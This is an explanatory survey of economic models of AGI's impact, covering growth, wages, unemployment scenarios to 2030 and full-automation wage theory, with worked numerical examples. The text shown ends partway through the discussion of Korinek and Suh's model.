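# Theoretical models of the societal impact of artificial general intelligence, and how mature they are

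## What counts as a model of AGI's impact on society?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Over the past 25 years, economists, joined more recently by a few political theorists, have built formal models of how it would affect growth, wages, firms, governments and the risk of catastrophe. No economy has yet run on AGI, so they have no data on its effects. Instead, they make assumptions about what machines can do and how firms use them, then work out what follows. Their results range from a gain too small to notice in any one year to an economy that doubles annually. Much of this variation comes from differences in their assumptions, including how they define AGI.

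### Models, scenarios and forecasts

A model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually equations, from which consequences follow. It can be very small. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on growth by multiplying three numbers: the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect, the fraction of tasks within those jobs that AI could do, and the productivity gain per task. He got about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to the notes to *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast from the Centre for Economic Policy Research. This is consistent with the ceiling of 0.66% over ten years that *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) attributes to him. Anyone who doubts the answer can identify which of the three numbers looks wrong, and making that possible is the main reason to build a model.

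A scenario is one run of a model, or one narrative, under stated assumptions and with no probability attached. RAND, a US research organisation, ran a growth model from 2025 to 2045 for two scenarios, one where people keep AI as a tool and one where they let AI agents act on their own. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the scenario with agents. RAND says these scenarios are not predictions, and in the one with agents it assumes that AI has already been made safe. The AI company Anthropic also ran one model at three settings, for modest, substantial and extreme change, which roughly match the range of published predictions.

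A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median member of a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, a prediction that will turn out to be right or wrong.

Modellers usually assume that AGI exists without predicting that it will. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount telling the economists at a 2025 conference to "suspend disbelief", assume that very powerful AI exists, and think through the effects on their own area. If that AI never arrives, the reasoning may still be sound, but it will describe an economy that doesn't exist.

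### Rival definitions

Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The wording resembles OpenAI's founding charter, and they acknowledge that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make "most". In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek require AGI to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which includes a tax lawyer's work but not a plumber's. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham requires AGI to do every task that any human can do, including esoteric skills and, through a robot, physical work.

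Other economists define the technology by its effect. The usual term is then transformative AI. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky used it in 2016 for AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, want something easier to measure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger on technology and innovation, gives their threshold as a rise in total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times historical averages. (Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined.)

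Even a numerical threshold is open to argument, because someone has to choose which period's average to use. Brookings' *Machines of mind* puts growth in US output per hour at over 3% a year from the Second World War until the early 1970s and much lower for most of the time since, so tripling the postwar rate is a far harder test than tripling the later one. In a 2024 draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the same three economists also listed a much higher threshold that others had proposed, output growth of at least 30% a year, which is about ten times the average of the industrial age. They were wary of thresholds based on the percentage of human tasks that AI can do, because the list of tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800.

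The labels "AGI" and "transformative AI" are no guide to whether an author is defining the technology by its capabilities or by its economic effects. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as software that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. This is a definition by capability, close to what Cunningham calls AGI. It is clearer to use "AGI" for what the machines can do and "transformative AI" for what happens to the economy.

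The choice of definition settles part of the answer in advance. If AGI does only most work, people do the rest, and the modeller has to find out how much that remaining work limits total output. If AGI does every task, no human work remains to limit output, and the modeller is left to study how fast the machines multiply and when land, energy or minerals run short. Cunningham uses this point against colleagues who expect bottlenecks (tasks or inputs that limit total output however abundant the others become). If a task still needs a person, he argues, AGI has not arrived yet. An economist who defines the technology by fast productivity growth cannot then ask whether it would speed up productivity, but can still ask what sort of AI would do so and who would gain.

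Forecast dates also depend on definitions. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that outperform humans at every task, would arrive by 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two milestones sound similar, but the second requires employers to put the machines to work.

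Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people build it into products and workflows, and its effects become measurable across society. After electricity reached American factories, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past delays may be a poor guide. AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

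### An economy with two tasks

Most of the models start from a production function, an equation that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A toy version shows how it works. Suppose an economy has only two tasks. Machines do all the desk work and people do all the hands-on work. There are 100 units of each, and output is 100. Writing D for desk work and H for hands-on work, a standard form is:

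Y = (½D^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one task can replace the other. It ranges from zero, where extra units of one task are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones, to infinity, where the tasks are interchangeable. When ε is below one, the scarce task limits output.

In this example, AI then improves until there are 1,000 units of desk work, while hands-on work stays at 100. The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, follows from the same equation because each input in a competitive market earns what one more unit of it would add to output.

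| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (any value) | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 91% | 165 |
| 1 | 316 | 50% | 158 |
| 2 | 433 | 24% | 104 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 550 | 9% | 50 |

The same tenfold improvement less than doubles output in one row and multiplies it by five and a half in another. At an elasticity of 0.5, hands-on work is a bottleneck, so even unlimited desk work could raise output only to 200, and the people who do the scarce task collect nearly all the income. At an elasticity of 2, the workers' share halves, but their income doubles because total income grows by much more than their share shrinks. Workers gain nothing only when the tasks are perfect substitutes. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that wages are falling. A model needs another assumption for wages to fall,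 such as machines and workers competing for the same land.

Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital (machines, buildings and the like) and labour at one or lower. That fits two long-run patterns in industrial countries that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957 and that have held up well since: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of income stays roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, which would end both patterns.

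The table also assumes that machines never learn the hands-on work, which fits a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks. If the machines have robot bodies, as Cunningham assumes, the ceiling of 200 disappears. Employers would also have little reason to pay a worker more than the cost of a robot that does the same job, except where customers want a human.

Economists calculate growth in total factor productivity as the output growth left over after accounting for extra hours of work and extra capital, as RAND explains in a separate paper. If firms did ten times as much desk work by buying ten times as many machines, output would rise but total factor productivity would not. It would rise if better software made the existing machines ten times as productive. Trammell and Korinek show that once machines can fully replace workers, output can grow exponentially just because machines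 build more machines, even if the machines themselves don't improve. Such an economy could boom for decades without meeting the productivity growth threshold for transformative AI.

### How the field grew

An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey begins with Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that AI would soon replace all human labour. In 1998, Joseph Zeira published a model in which either workers or machines could carry out a given activity. It became a foundation for later task-based models, which split production into many tasks and assign each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. In 2001, Robin Hanson applied similar economics to machines that could do every job. In that setting, rising wages eventually make such machines worth buying if they can be built at any price, so AGI can take over without a sudden breakthrough.

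For years this was a fringe subject. Trammell and Korinek note that most of the models of a "technological singularity" in Anders Sandberg's 2013 survey were not attempts to fit AI into standard economics. That changed after a 2017 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, and the resulting 2019 book. In it, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model to study automation in the production of both goods and ideas. Much of the later argument over growth starts from their paper. Most of the book, though, was about narrow systems built for specific tasks.

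Trammell and Korinek then wrote a survey that put the scattered models in a common notation, so that readers could see which assumptions led to which results. They issued it in 2023, and the final version appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. The conference where the organisers asked economists to suspend disbelief was held at Stanford in September 2025. The resulting NBER volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies on subjects from innovation and market structure to the loss of meaning in a world without work. The group of researchers is still small, and Korinek co-wrote the survey, the research agenda and the introduction to the NBER volume.

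*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) sorts the wider literature into three overlapping generations: work on AI as a tool for prediction, then task-based models of automation, then studies of generative and transformative AI. Ruan also argues that the gap between modest and dramatic estimates reflects different assumptions about which tasks AI covers and how quickly firms reorganise, as well as different forecasts.

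Some of the best-known models in this literature are not about AGI. Korinek has called Acemoglu's estimate a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024, which is a fair assessment but also shows the estimate's limits. Near-term task models are still included here because much of the long-run theory uses the same methods. But a ten-year estimate for existing AI and a long-run result about machines that do everything address different questions, so neither can refute the other. The table sorts the models into six families.

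| Family | Question | Usual time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How do output, jobs and wages change as firms hand particular tasks to AI? | About ten years or less |
| Long-run wages | What do people earn once machines can do all work? | The transition to full automation and the period after it, often without dates |
| Growth | Does growth speed up, and what could stop it? | From two decades to the indefinite long run |
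| Firms | How do companies and markets reorganise when expertise becomes cheap? | A short run with old ways of working, then a long run with new ones |
| Politics | Who holds power when rulers and owners depend less on other people's work and knowledge? | Usually undated |
| Catastrophe | How much growth or money is it worth giving up to lower the risk of disaster? | Decisions made now, weighed against the whole future |

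## How do near-term models get from AI use to output, jobs and wages?

### From one task to the whole economy

Economists who model the next few years usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to one such model, uses a nurse as its example. AI could order the ward's supplies without her and help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. It could also create work for her, such as checking how well an AI system triages new arrivals.

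In these task-based models, firms use either labour or capital for a task, depending on which costs less. Capital includes software and the computers it runs on. Suppose a lawyer earns $60 an hour and takes two hours to review a contract, so each review costs $120. The firm keeps using the lawyer if software costs $150 per review, but switches if the price falls to $80, saving $40, or a third of the cost.

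The lawyer loses much more than the firm saves, because the software now does all the work that earned the lawyer $120. Economists call this automation. With augmentation, AI would instead have helped the lawyer to finish in 80 minutes. The review would also have cost the firm $80 (ignoring the price of the AI), but the lawyer would have done the work and received the money.

Modellers get from contract reviews to the whole economy by using a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of all spending. If contract reviews made up 0.3% of spending, cutting their cost by a third would raise productivity by 0.1%. The gain for the whole economy is the sum of these increases across every task that AI affects.

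The sum is the same whether AI automates tasks or augments workers, and the modeller doesn't need to know how easily one task can replace another. But the theorem assumes efficient markets and is exact only for very small changes. When AI makes a task far cheaper, the task's share of spending changes, so using the old share makes the result inaccurate.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is small

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain from AI over ten years. The paper's calculation has four numbers, one more than the summary given earlier, because wages are only part of what a task costs:

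0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use on 23% of those within the decade. On the tasks where firms use it, AI would save 27% of the labour cost, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost. Multiplying these four figures gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, close to the ceiling of 0.66% mentioned earlier.

The estimate is small mainly because the first two numbers together leave AI with less than 5% of tasks after a decade. The calculation also takes the saving per task from experiments with early chatbots, holds it constant for ten years, and leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu suspected that even this result was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check.

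With different inputs, the same formula gives a gain about 30 times larger. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to estimate how much newer models help. It projects that the time needed for a task will fall by 8% a year, which leads to an average productivity gain of 175% over the decade. The formula then gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20%.

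Better AI explains only part of that difference. The new calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, and so assumes that firms use AI on every task it can help with. It also puts a very large percentage gain into a formula meant for small ones. Economists usually handle large gains with logarithms. A 175% gain is a factor of 2.75, whose natural logarithm is about 1.01. Using that figure reduces the result to about 11%, and restoring the 23% reduces it to under 3%. That is still about four times Acemoglu's estimate, which is a fairer measure of how much the newer experiments raise it.

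### Five inputs and two groups of workers

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to wages and unemployment with the three-setting Anthropic model mentioned earlier. They wrote the paper at Anthropic's research institute, though outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft. They compare each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year, and the scenarios end at the start of 2030.

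Five inputs describe AI:

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time (logarithm in brackets) | 35% (0.30) | 57% (0.45) | 123% (0.80) |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

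Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI does or helps with, which is 4%, 12% or 30% depending on the scenario. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the two numbers at 14% and 10%, which gives 1.4% of all work. AI's share of work would therefore have to grow more than eightfold in three and a half years to reach the substantial scenario, and about twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

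The extreme scenario still falls short of AGI. In it, AI affects about 80% of cognitive work, people use AI for 60% of that work, and machines take over no physical work.

The paper divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of US workers. AI directly affects these jobs but not the tasks of the remaining workers, such as builders, drivers and cleaners. The split is crude, since Anthropic names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into, yet the paper counts registered nurses as cognitive workers because they are healthcare practitioners.

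Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. This is the bottleneck case from the two-task economy above, where workers who do the scarce task gain most.

### Dividing a 3 percent gain

For the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

The 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI. The other numbers are the share of tasks affected, how often people use AI for them, and the logarithm of the gain. Productivity rises by about 3%. (The exact solution is 0.029.)

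In a competitive market, firms pay out everything they earn to workers and the owners of capital. The productivity gain therefore has to show up in wages, in the rental price of capital, or in both:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price ≈ 0.032

If the rental price of machines stays the same, wages rise by 0.032 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.5%, and workers get the whole gain. Standard theory predicts that the rental price will stay the same in the long run, because investors keep adding machines until the return on them falls back to normal.

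By 2030, investors won't have had time to add that many machines. Automated work needs chips and data centres, and a shortage pushes up their price. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price (a supply elasticity of 3). In this example, the rental price rises by 4.6%. Capital owners then take 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018, which is more than half of the gain, and wages rise by 1.9% instead of 5.5%.

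In the full simulation of the substantial scenario, productivity is 3.1% higher than without AI, but GDP is 8.3% higher. Most of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger. People can't consume all of the extra output, because replacing worn-out equipment in the additional capital stock would use up about 2.4% of GDP at the paper's depreciation rate of 5% a year.

### When the average wage falls

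Suppose the software in the first example had cost $115 per review instead of $80. The firm would still have switched and the lawyer would still have lost $120 of work, but the economy would have gained only $5. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation with such small savings "so-so automation". Firms need capital to replace the workers, and if capital is scarce, its price can rise by more than the saving. Wages then have to fall.

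Korinek and colleagues work out how responsive the supply of capital must be for the average wage to rise. With their income shares and elasticity of substitution, the minimum is roughly:

(1 ÷ 0.6) × [0.4 − 0.5 + ψ × ((1 − ρ) ÷ a − 0.5)]

Here ψ is the share of AI use that is automation, ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain. With the substantial scenario's values, the minimum is about 1.3, below the assumed value of 3. The minimum would be about 2.4 if that scenario had the extreme scenario's automation share and no new tasks.

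A larger productivity gain lowers the minimum. So for a given amount of automation, the average wage falls most, or rises least, when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

To see how bad this could get, Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation share, lack of new tasks and difficulty of changing occupation. They also lowered the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP was still 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would have taken 84% of the economy's gain.

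### Finding another job

AI also changes which tasks people do. When it helps workers do a task faster, the task gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, about half of the saved labour goes into doing more of the same task and the rest is free for other work. Automating a task frees all of its labour for other existing work, except for the people who move into newly created tasks.

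Meanwhile, demand for what the other occupations produce rises as the economy gets richer. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where faster design and permitting could lead to more building projects and so more demand for builders. The size of the labour force doesn't depend on AI, so unless unemployment changes, any jobs these occupations gain must be matched by losses in cognitive employment.

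Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive pay adjusts gradually rather than all at once. Each year it closes half of the gap to the wage at which firms would want to keep everyone still looking for cognitive work, and firms lay off the workers they don't want at the going wage. Those workers can look for jobs in either group, but they are much less likely to find one outside their own. In the modest scenario, searching outside the cognitive occupations is 17% as effective as searching within them, which is the estimate for normal times. It is 8% as effective in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

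The extreme scenario has a more optimistic assumption than the other two about how quickly employers outside the cognitive occupations advertise jobs. They advertise half of their unfilled need for workers each month, compared with a quarter in the substantial scenario and a tenth in the modest one. This makes up for some of the difficulty of switching.

### The three scenarios in 2030

Korinek and colleagues get these results for the start of 2030:

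| Outcome | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
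| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about as much to GDP as ten months of ordinary growth. Productivity is 0.7% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Acemoglu estimates about the same gain, but over a full decade.

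In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, when US GDP grew by 4.7%. Labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays within its normal historical range.

In the extreme scenario, the average wage of people who have jobs rises by almost 10%. But once the unemployed are included, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher.

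Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, and other workers gain slightly more than cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, could restore cognitive workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues say a transfer that large in response to technological change would be unprecedented.

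The three paths look much the same until 2027, so today's weak effects on employment don't rule any of them out. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities and adoption are growing. Unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs, according to the article.

### What the public expects

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the study in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues turned the answers into inputs and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question.

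The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, cognitive employment down 4.2% and overall unemployment at 4.6%. Opinions varied widely, and the middle half of respondents implied GDP gains of 3% to 19%. Of all respondents, 39% thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% thought it never would be.

The respondents didn't predict these economic outcomes themselves, and several features of the method affect the result. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues convert into 71% of cognitive work. But when people in cognitive jobs were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was only 27%. Using 27% instead of 71% would put the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects at about 17%, below even the modest scenario, and cut the productivity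 gain by more than half.

The question about time savings biases the result in the opposite direction. It was about tasks that today's AI does well, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030, which leaves out any improvement that people expect by then.

The survey also had no questions about new tasks, capital supply, wage rigidity or how fast employers advertise jobs. Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for these, which is partly why the results match that scenario. The survey is good evidence that people disagree about AI, but much weaker evidence that the public expects the substantial scenario.

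### How firm the results are

Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with different elasticities of capital supply. They usually assume an elasticity of 3. "Unlimited" means that investors supply any amount of capital at the old price.

| Result in 2030, compared with no AI | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
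| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

GDP rises in every run, but the average wage can rise or fall. The prediction that AI raises the average wage by 2030 therefore depends heavily on a number nobody has measured for an AI boom. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value of 3 is higher than historical saving rates would imply over five years. They chose it because computing capacity takes only a year or two to build and can attract investment from around the world. That is reasonable, but lower values become more plausible if chips or electricity are hard to get.

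Their model also doesn't connect the return on capital to the economy's growth rate. They say that connecting the two could raise the return substantially. Given how they divide the productivity gain, a higher return would leave less for wages.

Wage rigidity mostly determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, cognitive wages are 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. With very rigid pay, where half of the gap takes about seven years to close, cognitive wages are 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP varies less: it is 36.6% above the no-AI path with flexible pay and 29.2% above it with rigid pay. In the substantial scenario, the more rigid settings raise cognitive unemployment only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

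### What the model leaves out

Robots are probably the most important omission for wages. In the extreme scenario, workers outside the cognitive occupations earn a third more because AI makes everything except their work abundant. Capable robots would increase output further, but they would also compete for those jobs and leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into. Leaving robots out therefore makes the GDP figures too low and, most likely, the wage figures for physical work too high. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. The next section covers models of full automation, in which machines can do every job.

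The model also leaves out demand slumps. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. If many people lost their incomes, they would spend less, and other firms would lay off workers. Including this effect would lower GDP and raise unemployment, especially in the extreme scenario, where almost one in five cognitive workers is out of work. Task-based models can include it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) builds on the same kind of task model to study what happens when rapid AI adoption weakens demand.

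Spending on data centres has the opposite effect, because it adds to demand now, before AI has made anyone much more productive. The model leaves this out, and several of the economists who reviewed the draft wanted Anthropic to say so more clearly.

Politics could slow AI down or change who benefits from it. Axios mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, either of which would make the faster scenarios less likely. Governments might also respond to unemployment with retraining or income support. These policies could leave workers better off than one would expect from the wage figures, though their effect on GDP would depend on how they were designed.

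The results are too optimistic because all three scenarios assume that AI causes no disaster or financial collapse. The average GDP gain would be lower if it included those outcomes.

The model also understates the costs to individual workers. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns the same as every other worker outside the cognitive occupations. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically take pay cuts of 10% to 20%, and those who change occupation lose the most. However, some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. If those occupations grew instead, the model would overstate job losses.

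Stronger feedback from AI to research would raise the growth figures, perhaps by a lot. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI increases research only by making the economy richer, which enlarges the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. New ideas don't make AI more capable in the model, so users of the model have to add any gains from self-improving AI to the productivity input themselves.

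Economists disagree about how much this matters, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, work that still depends on people holds back growth. In another, by Tom Davidson, Korinek and others, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. More than one reviewer told Anthropic that its model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

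## What happens to wages if machines can do all work?

Once machines can do every job, including the physical work that the 2030 scenarios leave to people, wages can't rise above the cost of a machine that does the same job. Wages depend on how much that machine costs and what else it could be doing.

### Pay tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a way to turn compute, the processing power on which AI runs, into any kind of useful work. Each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly huge, amount of compute. This includes physical work, for which compute stands for a bundle of processing power and energy. The supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

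Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, such as energy production, logistics and science, and supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and design. The economy can grow forever while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, and the price of that work won't rise without limit. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because relying on a fixed number of people for any of it would limit growth. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

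An example with illustrative numbers shows how this affects pay. Suppose 100 people can each do one unit of desk work (D) or hands-on work (H), and output is 2√(D × H), which makes both tasks bottlenecks. Without AI, 50 people do each task, output is 100 and everyone earns 1. Then AGI arrives, and it needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of desk work and 4 to do a unit of hands-on work.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
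|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 20,000 | 2 | 1% |

At first, people leave the desk work to machines. Between 100 and 400 units of compute, all 100 people do hands-on work while machines do a growing amount of desk work. Hands-on work becomes scarcer, which pushes wages up. At 400 units, a worker costs as much as the compute that could do the same job. Machines then start doing hands-on work too, and wages stop rising.

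From that point on, each extra unit of compute adds half a unit of output. A person doing hands-on work saves 4 units of compute, so the wage is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Output becomes a simple sum:

Output = 0.5 × (compute + 4 × 100)

Before machines could do all work, more of one kind of work made the other more valuable. Once they can, people in this example add only the equivalent of 400 units of compute, and their share of income shrinks towards zero as the number of machines grows. Restrepo gets the same result for any production function with constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). If some supplementary work stays human, it adds a separate term to the sum, but it pays less than the cost of the compute that could replace it, because otherwise firms would automate it.

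To show how far labour's share could fall, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would perform at most about 10^28. But Restrepo puts today's computers at 10^21, which equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On these estimates, compute would have to grow enormously before human brains became a negligible share of total computing power.

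### Why wages need not fall

In the example, the wage can't fall below 1, its level without AI, however little compute AI needs. If both tasks needed half as much compute, a person would save 2 units instead of 4, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 2. The wage depends only on the ratio between the amounts of compute the two tasks need. If AI improved at hands-on work alone, until that also took 1 unit, the wage would fall back to 1.

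Restrepo's general argument uses an imaginary zone without AGI. If a representative group of workers moved there and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. The move couldn't raise the economy's total output, because competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible. The group must therefore have been adding at least as much to output outside the zone. Since workers there are paid what they add, the group's total pay must have been at least as high as its old wages.

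The guarantee covers the sum of all wages, so individual workers can still lose. A surgeon whose pay reflects a shortage of surgeons loses that premium when AI can perform surgery. How suddenly this happens depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm can spread immediately, wages jump up and down, and workers take a pay cut when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

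The argument also fails if workers need something else that is scarce, such as land. People in the AGI-free zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for their farms. Restrepo shows that wages and land income together would still rise, which would help landowners but may not help workers who rent. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

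The result that wages stagnate depends on a different assumption, that technology stops improving once AGI exists. When machines also do research in Restrepo's model, better technology multiplies the value of both compute and human work. Wages can then rise indefinitely, although labour's share of income still falls to zero.

### Is there a hardest task?

Similar assumptions can lead to a much bleaker result. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much compute a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's capacity is finite, machines eventually reach it and can then do everything. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people.

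Korinek and Suh model work as a fixed set of very small steps. In their model, a new job such as prompt engineering is a new combination of old steps, like defining a goal, reading an answer and deciding whether to try again. So new tasks, which help workers in near-term models, do not protect them in this one.

Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. People earn more than machines only while labour is the scarcer input. With Korinek and Suh's starting value of 4.6 units of capital per worker, that ends once machines can do 82% of tasks. There are then too many people for the remaining 18%, so some of them work alongside machines and earn only what a machine earns. This happens however hard it is to replace one task with another. Investment can prevent it, because more capital per worker raises the 82% threshold. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation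 and capital accumulation, which they simulate in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow at close to 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

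The 5-year and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

With the paper's numbers, capital can grow by about 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left for people shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, capital can't grow fast enough to keep up, and wages fall to the machine level. Slow progress in AI and a large supply of very hard tasks both protect workers by making the remaining tasks disappear more slowly.

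Under the formulas, the wage falls 64%, from 1.40 at the start to 0.5 after full automation. Restrepo's guarantee still holds, because it compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, and a worker in this model could produce only 0.5 with no machines at all. Korinek and Suh's workers start above that level because they already have a lot of capital to work with, and it can't yet do their jobs. After full automation it can, and its rental price rises from 0.16 to 0.5. Workers in an AGI-free zone would have to pay that higher price for their tools.

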